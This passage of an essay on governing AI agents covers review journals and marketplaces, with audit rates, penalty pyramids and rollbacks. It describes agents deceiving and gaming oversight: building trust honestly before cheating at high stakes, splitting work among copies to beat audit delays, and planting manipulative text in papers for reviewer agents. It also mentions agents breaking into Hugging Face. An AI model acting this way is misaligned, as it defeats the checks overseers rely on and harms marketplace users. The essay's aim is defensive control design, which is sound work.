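- **Accountable authority:** Those who make decisions should record their reasons, and others should be able to appeal.
- **Separate functions:** Different judgements should stay apart, such as whether a paper is sound and whether it is important.
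- **Independent perspectives:** Reviewers should come from different operators and, where possible, different models, and should record their judgements before seeing anyone else's.
- **Criticism and correction:** Published findings should remain open to challenge.
- **Human direction:** People should set the goals and the acceptable risks, while agents choose how to pursue the goals.
- **Adaptation:** Designers should compare rules by experiment and revise them.

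MoltJournal uses the first five principles. Only the one about contributions deals mainly with selfishness. Several of the others would be needed even if every agent were a knight, because well-meaning reviewers that run on the same model can all miss the same error. Independent reviewers also make it harder for two operators to approve each other's papers, but the operators could still collude if the journal often assigned them to review each other.

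Törnberg reports no results from the journal, which he runs. He proposes giving similar populations of agents different rules and comparing the work they produce. A test of the credit system should measure the quality of reviews as well as their number, and should include agents that reviewed willingly before credits existed.

### Which designs fail against an adversary?

A designer can't rely on random audits to deter an adversary. Small first penalties are worse, because they give the adversary time to keep doing harm. If a marketplace moves up one step of a six-step pyramid of penalties each week, an adversary can continue for five weeks before the marketplace expels it. An adversary could also review papers properly until it had enough credits to submit fraudulent ones. Törnberg notes that papers may contain material designed to manipulate the agents that review them.

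Identifiers help investigators find who was responsible, but usually only after the harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face already had a known operator, and investigators traced them to OpenAI. Faster tracing might have shortened the attack but wouldn't have prevented it. An identifier prevents harm only when someone refuses to deal with an agent that lacks one, and even then an adversary may be able to steal one.

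Ayres and Braithwaite found a similar problem in business regulation. Inspectors told them of nursing home owners who resented government orders so much that they let the authorities close their homes rather than comply. Fines couldn't influence these owners, so the regulator had to be able to take away their licences or move their residents elsewhere. The equivalent for an AI agent is to withdraw its permissions, isolate it from other systems or require approval before it acts. Expelling an agent works only if all its copies are expelled too.

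These measures work whatever the agent wants, but they restrict knights too. A designer who applied them to every act would again be writing every rule for the worst member.

### Matching strictness to stakes

One option is to make the rules stricter for acts that are harder to undo. Chan and colleagues propose "rollbacks", which void or reverse what an agent has done. If a marketplace can cancel a mistaken order and refund the buyer, it can let the agent act freely and audit a few orders afterwards. But once an agent has published a customer's password, the marketplace can't make it secret again, so it has to check before the agent acts.

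Suppose an agent performs 1,000 acts, of which 990 are reversible and 10 are not. If the marketplace audits 5 percent of the reversible acts and checks every irreversible one before it goes ahead, it makes about 60 checks and leaves the other 94 percent of the agent's acts alone.

Advocates of the pyramid accept something similar. Tena-Sánchez reports that Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky, who study environmental regulation, advise using several safeguards at once, rather than climbing the pyramid step by step, when a violation could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Braithwaite agrees that the pyramid can be bad advice in such cases, such as when a hijacker has begun to kill hostages.

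Gunningham and Grabosky also recommend setting the alarm to go off well before any harm occurs, so that there is time to respond. In the Hugging Face incident, an alarm triggered by the first unauthorised messages between agents would have given OpenAI about three days to intervene before the attack, even though such messages look harmless compared with a break-in.

Hume's assumption of knavery is a reasonable minimum for irreversible acts, because a designer who trusts the wrong agent can't correct the mistake. If a single act could be catastrophic, assuming knavery may not be cautious enough, and the designer needs controls that would work against an adversary, at least for that act.

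One objection is that knaves will behave well until the stakes are high. In the audit example, a knave reports small deliveries honestly because it can't expect to gain by cheating, so it can build up a perfect record without giving up anything. If it is then trusted with a delivery on which it could gain 10,000 by cheating, and the audit rate and penalty stay the same, its expected gain from cheating is 9,490.

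Ayres and Braithwaite recognise that some businesspeople act responsibly only until enough money is involved. They argue that responding to each firm's latest conduct still works best, because it suits both responsible firms and purely selfish ones. But this approach punishes a violation in later dealings, so it offers little protection if the agent takes the 10,000 and leaves. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion fails against a purely selfish firm that the regulator meets only once.

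The marketplace should therefore base its checks on what the agent could do next, and not relax them because the agent was honest when little was at stake. It could ask for a larger deposit instead, but at an audit rate of 5 percent, it would need a deposit of more than 190,000 to deter an agent from cheating for a gain of 10,000. Checking the delivery before releasing payment would usually be cheaper. A rule that applies to every large delivery also gives a knight less reason to think the marketplace suspects it in particular.

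Fast agents can turn small stakes into large ones. Suppose the penalty of 200 comes from being expelled, so an agent can lose it only once, and audit results arrive at the end of the day. An agent that cheats on 1,000 deliveries that day keeps about 9,500 and loses 200. With these numbers, cheating is profitable even if the agent can complete only four deliveries before the first result. The marketplace could delay payment until the results arrive, or limit how many unaudited deliveries an operator's agents can have in total. A limit for each agent would not be enough, because the operator could divide the work among copies.

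Strict rules may also drive agents to systems with fewer safeguards. Hadfield and colleagues suggest tight limits on agents' access to payment systems, but warn that agents might then turn to cryptocurrencies, which have no built-in identity checks and no way to reverse a payment. A designer who made bank transfers too difficult could therefore push fraud out of a system where victims can recover their money.
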